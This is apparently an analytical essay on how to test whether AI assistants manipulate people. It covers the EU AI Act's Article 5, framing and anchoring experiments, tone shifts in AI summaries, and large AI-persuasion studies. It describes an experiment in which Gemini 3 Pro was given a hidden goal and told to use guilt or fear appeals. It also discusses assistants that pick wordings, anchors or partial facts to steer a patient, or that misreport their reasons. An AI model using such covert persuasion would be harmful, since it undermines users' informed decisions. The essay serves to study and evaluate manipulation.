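Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI outright, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Its main provision on manipulation has several conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or have that as their objective.
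3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

A separate provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, state that a company need not intend the harm, and that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines likewise distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

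The condition about what people would otherwise have decided resembles the invariance test, but the Act does not specify what to compare the decision with. The comparison could be with another wording, a fuller answer or no AI system at all. A patient might accept the treatment in one of these cases and refuse it in another.

Franklin and colleagues complained that a draft from June 2023 left key terms undefined. They propose that a decision is informed if the person understands the matter, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands how the AI is influencing her. The third condition makes the definition circular when applied to this ban. To show that a technique is manipulative, a regulator would have to show that it impairs informed decisions, and a decision would be informed only if nobody had manipulated the person. The other three conditions avoid this problem,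 and the patient in the commission case probably would not meet the last one.

Franklin and colleagues also want the law to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. A system could gradually change what someone wants and cause harm only much later, when she acts on her new preferences. By then it would be difficult to connect the harm to the system.

The fuel case is clearly lawful because of the condition about harm. The safety award probably is too, unless the car is dangerous. The commission and the reminder about the children could breach the ban if they led patients to accept treatments that seriously injured them. If the treatment were only overpriced, a regulator would first have to show that the financial harm was significant.

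### The verdicts side by side

| Test | Survival rate quoted for a commission | Clearer fuel figures | Only one safety award mentioned | Guilt about the children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Endorsement | Depends on what the patient would endorse | Passes | Fails if informed buyers would prefer the other car | Depends on what the patient would endorse |
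| Incentive, intent and covertness | Fails | May fail if the assistant doesn't explain | Fails if buyers think the advice is impartial | Passes, or counts as coercion |
| Process | Fails | Passes | Unclear | Fails in most versions |
| Disclosure | Fails | Passes | Fails if buyers think the advice is impartial | Probably fails |
| Article 5 | Lawful without significant harm | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful without significant harm |

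The invariance test is the only one that clearly gives the wrong answer about the fuel figures, and it does not flag the award or guilt cases. It gives a definite answer in the commission case, so it is useful for checking wording, but it is too narrow to define manipulation.

### Whether every answer misleads about something

Some critics think that no test based purely on effects can work, because a capable AI would almost always fail it. Any answer affects many of the listener's beliefs and is likely to make some of them less accurate. For example, a patient who hears that 80% of patients survive may understand the treatment better but wrongly assume that the survivors recover quickly. If an answer affects 100 beliefs, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming less accurate, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

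Counting only the errors that the AI foresees doesn't help, because a capable system will foresee some errors whatever it tells the patient. An evaluator also can't require the patient to become wrong about everything, because then no answer would count as misleading.

These critics conclude that the difference lies in the speaker's motive. A doctor who tells a patient that the heart is a pump gives her a crude picture of it. He isn't deceiving her if this is his first step towards explaining what is wrong with one of her valves, but he probably is if he says it to stop her asking about the valve. She could have the same beliefs after either conversation.

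Tarsney's definitions partly address this objection, because a statement is deceptive only with respect to a particular question and manipulative only with respect to a particular choice. The patient's mistake about recovery times doesn't make the answer deceptive about survival. But somebody has to decide which questions matter, and an operator could pick those on which its assistant does well. The invariance test must likewise be limited to particular decisions, since for any rewording, an evaluator who checked enough decisions would eventually find one it affected.

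The objection therefore defeats a definition under which an answer is misleading if it makes any belief worse. It is much weaker against a test that concerns one decision, such as whether to accept the treatment. One conversation still isn't enough for such a test to distinguish between the two doctors, but an evaluator could also look at what each tells other patients and at what he does next, since one of them goes on to explain the valve.

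### What an evaluator has to find out

An evaluator's choice between these tests may depend more on what she can observe than on which definition she prefers. The invariance test needs only equivalent messages and people's decisions, which an outsider can collect. Only the endorsement test requires her to find out what people would think after seeing all the available information, and she has to pay them to read it.

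Applying the test of incentive, intent and covertness requires either the developer's account of what it rewarded in training or enough examples of the system's behaviour to infer a simple objective. It also requires knowing how much users understood about the influence. The disclosure test depends on the system's reason for choosing a message, which a manipulative system may misreport.

A process test needs a theory of what counts as good reasoning. An evaluator who has one can look for manipulative tactics in transcripts before a company releases the system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives this as one reason to study process as well as outcomes.

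Article 5 requires evidence that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, which is hard to obtain by experiment. The Google DeepMind researchers used small stakes because causing participants real harm would be unethical, so even a very large effect in a study like theirs would not show a violation of Article 5.

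## How far equivalent wordings and anchors move people's decisions

The invariance test is worth running only if equivalent wordings change people's decisions enough to matter. Experiments have found shifts of up to 50 percentage points in some tasks and almost none in others, so an evaluator can't rely on one average for all framing.

In 1998, the psychologists Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth sorted the experiments into three kinds: attribute framing, risky-choice framing and goal framing. They thought the three kinds of framing worked through different mental processes. Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. Later reviews of goal framing found very small effects, most of them not statistically significant.

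Researchers have studied risky-choice framing more than any other kind, but patients are most likely to encounter attribute framing, such as when an assistant quotes a survival rate.

### Survival and mortality figures for lung cancer

The lung cancer experiment that Tversky and Kahneman recount comes from a 1982 article by Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Tversky. They recruited 238 outpatients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, and asked them to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. These are the results for people who knew which treatment was which:

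| Group | Chose radiation after survival figures | Chose radiation after mortality figures | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22% of 59 | 40% of 60 | 18 points |
| Students | 17% of 101 | 43% of 196 | 26 points |
| Physicians | 16% of 87 | 50% of 80 | 34 points |

Medical training clearly didn't protect the physicians, whose decisions shifted the most. The groups were small enough, though, that chance could explain the gap between physicians and patients.

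That result is hard to explain if people respond to what the wording implies about the usual death rate, because physicians should have needed that hint least. Everyone also saw figures for both treatments in the same terms, so they could judge each treatment against the other. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

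McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments. A name adds information, so this isn't a framing effect, but it shows that people brought their own opinions of surgery to the task.

*Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* describes a later experiment in which one group saw both survival and mortality figures. That group and the group who saw only survival figures both chose surgery more readily than people who saw only mortality figures. In that experiment, it was the mortality wording that led to a different decision from the fuller description.

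### Averages across many studies

Reviewers often report framing effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.6 corresponds roughly to 36% of one group and 64% of the other choosing an option.

In 1998, Anton Kühberger combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 people doing widely varying tasks and found an average framing effect of *d* = 0.31. In 1999, he and his colleagues looked only at problems resembling the Asian disease problem. In those, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a shift of 22 points.

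Journals tend to publish positive results, which can make an effect look larger than it is. Kühberger and Alexandra Steiger corrected for this in 2018 and estimated the effect at 0.52, higher than Kühberger's original average. The Many Labs project avoided the problem by having 36 research groups run the same study and pooling all their data whatever the results. It found a *d* of 0.60 in 2014. A later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size.

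Framing has a real and moderately large effect on risky choices, though it is typically about half the 50 percentage points that Tversky and Kahneman first reported. Steiger and Kühberger found average effects from 0.16 to 0.91 for different versions of the task. McKenzie and colleagues note that framing affects choices differently when a problem gives the percentage of lives saved instead of the number. This matters for AI assistants because they often quote percentages.

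Reviewers have pooled less of the evidence on attribute framing. Dolgopolova and colleagues' 2021 review of 25 studies on food found an average *d* of 0.47, but the effect was large for people's attitudes (0.82) and almost zero for their intentions (0.05). If the same is true elsewhere, a wording that makes a patient think better of a treatment may not make her more likely to have it. Evaluators should therefore measure what people choose as well as how they rate the options.

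### Decisions with real consequences

Most of these experiments are about imaginary diseases and money. In 2002, Kühberger and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payments and found the usual framing effect with both, but only when the sums were fairly large. When little was at stake, people gambled under either wording.

Field experiments also find large shifts. In 2009, Simon Gächter and colleagues reported on an economics conference that charged more for late registration. Some people received an email calling the difference a discount for registering early, and others received one calling it a penalty for registering late. Among PhD students, 67% registered early after reading about the discount and 93% after reading about the penalty. The wording made no significant difference among more senior economists.

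Hal Hershfield, Suzanne Shu and Shlomo Benartzi tested a savings app in 2020. About 30% of new users signed up for a regular deposit when the app described it as $5 a day, compared with about 7% when it described it as $150 a month. The amounts are equal over a 30-day month, but if the money leaves the account on different days, the plans are not quite equivalent, and someone paid weekly might have a reason to prefer one.

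Wording can also affect what happens after a decision. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?*, a review of research on side effects that arise from people's expectations, describes a study of flu vaccination among patients with heart or lung disease. Some patients read that 60% of people will not get a sore arm, and others read that 40% will. Three days later, those who had read the positive version reported fewer side effects and had taken less time off work. An assistant that used the positive version might therefore help patients, which supports the objection that a rewording can be good for the person who hears it. But the evidence is mixed. In a study of placebo tablets, positive wording reduced the number of people who reported any side effect, but it did not reduce the number or severity of side effects among those who reported some.

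### When the same person sees both wordings

In most framing experiments, each person sees only one wording, as a patient usually does when she asks an AI assistant a question. Researchers can also show everyone both wordings and count how many people change their choice. This tells them more about individuals, but participants may notice that both wordings describe the same problem.

McKenzie and colleagues did this with a version of the Asian disease problem. The sure option attracted 71% of participants when it was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths, a shift of 16 points. About 20% of participants changed their choice in the way a framing effect predicts. If so, about 4% must have changed in the opposite direction, since the difference between the two groups of switchers has to equal the overall shift. That is some reassurance for an evaluator who worries that equal averages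 could hide large effects in opposite directions, at least for this problem. (These figures leave out the 47% of participants who failed a difficult comprehension question.)

Many people who respond differently to the two wordings don't regret it. In 1993 Deborah Frisch asked such people whether the two versions called for the same answer. In one experiment 69% said they did, but in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate the leanness of ground beef described as 85% lean and then as 15% fat, and 45% gave the two descriptions different ratings. When the researchers put the descriptions side by side and let everyone revise, only 15% changed anything.

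These answers count against Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people want to obey invariance. They are weaker evidence that responding to the wording is reasonable, since people often defend choices they have just made.

Thinking harder about a choice sometimes reduces the framing effect. Takemura found in 1994 that the effect disappeared when people had to justify their choice in writing, and in 2008 Almashat and colleagues reduced it in medical decisions by having people first list each treatment's advantages and disadvantages. These results fit better with the idea that a frame directs attention to some considerations at the expense of others. If people were only drawing a sensible inference from the speaker's words, reflection should not have removed the effect so easily.

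Predicting who will be susceptible is harder. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) reports two experiments with 506 people in total. Comfort with numbers, enjoyment of thinking and scores on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers all failed to predict who would choose in line with the frame. This measure of susceptibility is imprecise, because each person saw only one wording and some would have chosen the same option anyway. Still, the result suggests that an AI could not easily identify susceptible users from their general style of thinking.

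### Describing the sure option in full

In the Asian disease problem, the sure programme's description mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, whereas the gamble's description covers both possible results. In 1995, Kühberger added the missing half ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved") and the framing effect disappeared. Several later studies found the same.

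This gave critics a strong argument. If the effect depends on leaving something out, it may show only that people react to omissions, which the invariance test doesn't address. But most of the studies that found no effect had fewer than 100 participants in the relevant comparison, too few to rule out a modest effect.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, varied which half of each option people read. They found that an effect remained even with complete descriptions, though only 97 people took part in that comparison. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. These are some of his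 results, with the sure options worded as they would be for 600 people at risk and the gamble described in full throughout:

| Sure option in the "saved" version | Sure option in the "die" version | Chose the gamble, "saved" | Chose the gamble, "die" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 are saved | 400 die | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| 200 are saved, 400 are not saved | 200 do not die, 400 die | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
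| 200 are saved | 200 do not die | 23.8% | 25.5% | 1.7 points |
| 400 are not saved | 400 die | 35.2% | 47.5% | 12.3 points |

The usual framing problem, in the top row, changes two things at once, because it replaces the survivors with the dead and the word "saved" with "die". The other figures help to separate these. Moving from "200 are saved" to "400 are not saved" raises the share choosing the gamble by 11.4 points, and replacing "not saved" with "die" adds another 12.3. Taking the steps in the other order gives 1.7 points for "do not die" and 22 for the switch to the dead. Either way the total is 23.7, but the amount due to each change depends on the order. (Most of these groups had only about 60 people, so a difference of a few points means little.)

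When the descriptions were complete, the framing effect was less than half its usual size, though still statistically significant. Defenders of the invariance test can therefore argue that wording affects people even when nothing is left out, but critics can argue that most of the usual effect comes from incomplete descriptions.

DeKay explains the remaining effect by suggesting that people find "400 are not saved" less bad than "none are saved", and "200 do not die" less good than "none die". He estimated from the data that if "200 are saved" is worth +1, "400 are not saved" is worth −0.23. The complete sure option therefore averages about +0.39, while the gamble averages 0 because "all are saved" and "none are saved" cancel out. When the options are worded in terms of dying, the signs reverse and the sure option averages −0.39. People therefore lean towards the sure option when they read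 about saving and away from it when they read about dying, even though both versions give all the numbers. DeKay had not planned this version of the model, but it also fitted the earlier experiment's data well.

Leaving out half of both options had a much larger effect. When people read that 200 would be saved for sure and that the gamble had a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, only 11.3% gambled. When they read that 400 would die for sure and that the gamble had a 1/3 chance of no deaths, 82.3% gambled, a difference of 71 percentage points. Both sets of statements are true, but they are not equivalent, since a 1/3 chance that nobody dies doesn't tell the reader what happens otherwise. An AI could therefore steer people more by choosing which half of each option to mention than by rewording complete descriptions, and the invariance test would not catch it.

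### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

Another objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent as people understand them. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". The sure programme would then be better in the first version than in the second, and people would have good reason to choose differently.

David Mandel tested this in 2014 by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when outcomes were described as lives saved and 26% when they were described as deaths, a shift of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a shift of 16 points. But the reduction was not statistically significant. He had about 38 people in each group, so the true shift with "exactly" could plausibly have been anything from slightly below zero to 38 points.

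In *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a blog post about Mandel's paper, the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group. They found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the same word in class demonstrations with 250 students over two years. The sure option was chosen by 63% when it was described as saving 200 lives and by 25% when it was described as letting 400 people die.

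In another of Mandel's experiments, participants explained how they understood the numbers. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* reports that the framing effect appeared among those who read them as "at least" but not among those who read them as exact. This supports Mandel's view, but he did not assign people to interpretations at random. People who read the numbers as exact may differ in other ways that make them less responsive to wording.

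McKenzie and colleagues, themselves critics of description invariance, doubt that reading numbers as minimum amounts explains much, because framing effects also occur with sums of money, which people would hardly read that way. The larger experiments with "exactly" favour the defenders of description invariance on this point. An evaluator should still use the word in her messages, since it is easy to add and removes one possible justification for a shift in people's decisions.

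### Making the speaker's choice uninformative

If people respond to what a speaker's choice of words reveals, the framing effect should shrink when that choice reveals nothing. In experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues, the effect was weaker with competing speakers, which gives the critics some support. However, it usually persisted when speakers had little choice of words, which gives some support to the defenders.

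The evidence on expertise is also mixed. The basketball fans who did well on a quiz showed a smaller framing effect, as the critics predict. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, though, people's own ratings of their basketball knowledge made no significant difference. Leong and colleagues had not designed that experiment to study knowledge, and people may be poor judges of their own, so the quiz is better evidence. The critics have more trouble explaining the physicians in the lung cancer experiment, who were experts and whose choices still shifted by 34 points.

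The evidence supports the critics' account better for attribute framing than for risky choices. Inferences alone can produce an attribute framing effect, but nobody has yet shown what a listener should infer from the way a risky choice is worded.

### Numbers that people should ignore

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates and decisions to shift toward a number they saw beforehand. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of students. The students first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for students who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Paying students for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

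One measure of an anchor's pull is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 36%.

A value of 0% would mean that people ignored the wheel, and 100% that they simply repeated its number.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested German legal professionals in 2006. In one experiment, participants read about a fictional shoplifting case and set the prosecutor's demand, in months, by rolling a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 recommended an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who rolled 9 recommended 7.81, so the gap between the sentences was about 42% of the gap between the demands. Experienced participants were influenced too in this series of experiments. In another experiment, participants thought of incriminating arguments more readily after a high demand, which suggests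 that the number had changed which facts came to mind. No real defendant was involved, and in court a judge would also hear from the defence.

Anchoring replicates very well when people have to estimate something they don't know. The Many Labs project tested four estimates, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and found effects ranging from a little over 1 standard deviation to more than 2, several times the size of the framing effect it measured. One group read that the distance is longer than 1,500 miles, and another read that it is shorter than 6,000 miles. Both statements are true, so the experiment shows how far a speaker can move an estimate without lying. The group that read "longer than 1,500 miles" gave lower estimates on average, even though that statement, taken literally, is a reason to raise an estimate and the other is a reason to lower it.

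The evidence for anchoring is weaker when the number is plainly unrelated to the question, and when the decision is about money. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary anchor changed how much people wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound. They found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In 2020, David Shanks and colleagues tested whether a number that merely appears nearby, such as one in a restaurant's name, changes what people expect to pay, and found no reliable effect. To influence a user with an anchor, an assistant would probably have to get the user to consider the number as a possible answer, not just mention it in passing.

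### An AI's estimate as the anchor

Users are very likely to consider an estimate or recommendation that an AI gives them. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same estimate, and let them revise their guesses. Those who believed the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people.

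In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists had reason to trust the system, because its suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct.

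In these studies the AI's answer might have been useful evidence, so moving towards it is not necessarily a mistake. If the user's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the share of the distance she should move is

*w* = *σ*ᵤ² / (*σ*ᵤ² + *σ*ₐ²),

where *σ*ᵤ and *σ*ₐ are the typical sizes of her errors and the AI's. Suppose a patient guesses that she will need 6 weeks to recover from an operation, and the assistant says 16. If her guesses are typically off by 6 weeks and the assistant's by 3, then *w* = 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8, and she should revise her guess to 14 weeks. If she moves only 40% of the way, to 10 weeks, she has given the assistant too little weight. The same 40% pull from a pair of dice would be entirely unjustified, since their number has no connection with the answer.

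A better way to isolate anchoring is to hold the AI's advice fixed and change when people see it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues did this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings straight away, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Both groups eventually had the same X-ray and the same advice, so this is close to a test of invariance. The study doesn't show which order is better, because people may also stick too closely to an answer they have written down.

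### Invariance under irrelevant additions

An anchor adds a statement, whereas a change of frame rewords the existing message. "The operation costs $9,000" and "The operation costs $9,000, and the surgeon's car cost $60,000" are not equivalent, because the second contains a fact that the first doesn't. The original test therefore doesn't apply here, even if mentioning the car makes the operation seem cheap.

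To cover such cases, an evaluator would have to require that a decision stay the same when she adds a true but irrelevant statement. Let *m* be the original message, and let *r* and *r*′ be any two irrelevant truths, one of which may be silence. The largest shift is then

Δ⁺ = max over *a*, *r*, *r*′ of | *p*(*a* | *m*, *r*) − *p*(*a* | *m*, *r*′) |.

This looks like the original measure, but it depends on a judgment that the original doesn't need. An evaluator can check that 80% alive means 20% dead with a subtraction, whereas someone has to decide which truths are irrelevant. One definition is that *r* is irrelevant to an unknown *X* if it should not change the probability of *X* for a person who has read *m* and has background knowledge *K*:

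*P*(*X* | *m*, *r*, *K*) = *P*(*X* | *m*, *K*).

The answer depends on *K*. A large hospital, such as one with 640 beds, may perform an operation more often, and surgeons who do it often may have better results. Someone who knows this could reasonably be reassured by the number of beds, even though it seems unrelated to a patient's chance of surviving the operation. Even a person who doesn't know it might suppose the assistant had a reason for mentioning the beds, so the objection that a speaker's choices carry information applies here too.

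Random numbers avoid the difficulty if people know they are random, which is why the wheel and dice experiments are so clear. But an assistant rarely has a reason to show a patient a random number. Outside the laboratory, the evaluator could ask experts which facts are relevant, though they may disagree. She could also ask users on reflection, but the anchor may affect how relevant the number seems to them by bringing certain arguments to mind.

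The more likely anchors are relevant truths. Suppose recovery takes 4 to 16 weeks. An assistant that wants the patient to accept can say that some people are back at work in 4 weeks, and one that wants her to refuse can say that some are off work for 16. The extended test doesn't apply because both facts matter to her decision, and the original test doesn't apply because neither fact implies the other. An evaluator would have to compare each message with the full range, as Tarsney's standard of semi-ideal conditions would suggest. The original test can still check whether the patient's decision changes when the assistant gives the range as "16 weeks at worst, 4 at best" instead of "4 to 16 weeks".

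### The open disputes and how to settle them

Researchers now agree that equivalent wordings can change choices in experiments. They mainly disagree about whether the effect that remains when options are fully described involves an inference from the speaker's words. The coin-toss experiment proposed earlier could settle this if its options were described in full and included the word "exactly".

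Such an experiment would have to be large. If the ordinary shift is about 10 points, as DeKay found, and the coin toss removes it completely, researchers would need roughly 670 people in each of four groups (two wordings, each chosen by a speaker or by a coin) to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. This assumes that each person makes one choice. If the coin toss only halved the shift, researchers would need about four times as many people. The studies with a few dozen people per group were too small to answer the question.

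It is also unclear how much attribute framing affects what people do, rather than what they think of an option. The gap between attitudes and intentions in the food studies suggests the effect on decisions could be small, but the savings app suggests some rewordings have a large effect. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who face a real choice between two reasonable treatments, showing them either survival or mortality figures at random, with their informed consent, and recording which treatment they receive.

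Researchers disagree about how much of an AI's anchoring effect is justified. To test this, they could record people's own estimates, show them estimates from an AI whose accuracy is known, and compare how far people move toward the AI's estimates with the weight *w* that its accuracy warrants. They could then randomly vary whether the AI, reporting its range truthfully, gives the low or high end first. Any difference between the two groups would come from the order of the numbers, not the AI's accuracy.

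## Whether AI-written text moves decisions through wording alone

The invariance test directly concerns the claim that people decide differently when an assistant words the same content differently. Two other claims are easily confused with this one but bear on the test less directly. An AI system may change the tone of a text it summarises without affecting readers, and talking to an AI may change people's opinions because it tells them something new.

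### Summaries that change the tone of their source

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source text and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. Their measure is the share of the *n* summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

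φ = (number of summaries with a different label from their source) / *n*

φ averaged 21.86% across the four models and both sets of texts. The lowest figure for any model was 14.5% and the highest was 34.5%, both for reviews.

Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. Depending on the model and the type of text, only 0.1% to 4% of summaries turned a positive text negative or a negative one positive. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the summaries tended to make products sound slightly worse.

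Some of the changes may also be errors by the model that did the labelling. If it labelled 90% of texts correctly and its errors were random, it would give different labels to about 18% of pairs with the same tone. It probably tends to make the same error on a text and its summary, which would lower this figure, but a judge is most likely to be inconsistent on borderline cases between neutral and positive.

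Even a real change of tone may come from leaving out facts, not just from wording. If a review praises a headset's sound and complains about its battery, a summary that mentions only the sound will be more positive. Alessa and colleagues separately found that about 6% of summaries resembled the beginning of the text noticeably more than the middle, which suggests that the models sometimes drop material.

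They tried 18 ways to reduce these and other problems and report that targeted methods can work. To preserve the tone, they told models not to alter it or leave out any part of the text, asked them to reason step by step, or made negative words less likely to appear. That last method could backfire with the interviews, because all four models turned negative texts neutral more often than they turned neutral texts negative.

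The four models were GPT-3.5, two small Llama models and a small Phi model, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. The 2025 paper also assumes, citing Tversky and Kahneman, that a change of tone affects readers, but does not test this. A later version adds a small experiment in which people said they would buy a product 52% of the time after reading the original review and 84% after reading an AI summary. But a summary is shorter than the review and may omit its complaints, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from wording.

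### How much of AI persuasion comes from facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that facts, or at least claims that sound like facts, are persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.6 points for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two strategies that depend more on how a speaker approaches the listener, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

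The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had fully trained. These figures concern differences between conditions, so they don't show how much of the AI's overall persuasive effect came from facts.

Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 9.4 points. At that rate, the claims would account for roughly 1.7 points (5.6 × 0.3), less than a fifth of the effect. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had 22.1 claims per conversation and an estimated effect of 15.9 points. Its 16.5 additional claims would account for most of its advantage over the average condition, about 5 of 6.5 points.

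The rest can't all be attributed to wording, because it includes arguments that nobody can fact-check, such as an appeal to fairness, and the effect of having someone respond to one's objections. The 0.3-point rate is also a correlation, and the first few claims may matter more than later ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to a search for effective wording. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this raised the effect by 2.3 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation, but at 0.3 points each, those would explain only about 0.35 points of the increase. The selected replies must have been more persuasive for some other reason, perhaps because they used more relevant facts or because they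 put the same facts more effectively. The experiment can't show which, because the replies differed in content as well as wording. With models that developers had already trained extensively, selecting replies added only 0.6 points on average.

Personalisation had even less effect. Telling the AI about the person it was talking to, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, added about 0.4 points. This makes it somewhat less worrying that an AI could give each patient whichever wording works on her. But political opinions may be a poor guide to treatment decisions, and nobody had trained these models specifically to choose between equivalent wordings.

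### What an AI loses when it has to write like a person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

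The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while human debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had been coached on its methods fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion (*R*² = 0.89). Once the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant.

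This makes it unlikely that the AI was more persuasive because it chose its words better. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted words that express conviction, and found that the AI used fewer intensifiers than people did, though it also hedged less. Adjusting for these features didn't reduce its advantage. However, this result only concerns the gap between AI and people, which would be the same if both gained equally from skilful wording.

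There is also some doubt about whether more claims persuade people by informing them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. One explanation the researchers suggest is that listeners might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

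An invariance test could check this explanation. "The treatment works for 80% of men and 80% of women" gives a patient the same information as two separate sentences, one about each sex, but it looks like one argument instead of two. If splitting such sentences made a message more persuasive, some of the apparent effect of information would come from presentation.

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but one measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a human canvasser. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) got a different result when people discussed a donation with an adviser. AI advisers shared more facts than human ones and seemed more convincing,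 but donations were no different from those of people who got no advice. The two results don't contradict each other, because an AI told to pursue donations probably pushes harder than an adviser. But an adviser who shares facts and seems convincing does not always change what people do.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Salant and Siegel expect the effect of a frame to wear off. But these results count against treating fading as a sign that wording caused the persuasion, since persuasion that depended on many claims faded too, perhaps because people forgot the claims.

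### Adding manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind's experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* come somewhat closer to varying style. The 10,101 participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a given direction. In one version, it was told to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other, it was not told to use such tactics, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

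Participants first gave their opinion, and some leaned away from the side that the AI or the cards supported. The first three rows show how many of these people switched sides. The other rows show how many participants overall then committed some of their bonus by donating it to a campaign group, investing it or spending it on a supplement trial.

| Outcome | AI told to use tactics | AI given only a goal | Cards |
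|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Paid for supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Comparing the AI with the cards doesn't isolate wording, because a conversation can include facts and arguments that the cards don't. The two AI versions are more alike. In the policy conversations, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. The share of people who switched sides was only about 3 points higher with the instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was similarly small for investments. Supplements were the only topic where the instruction clearly made people more likely to switch.

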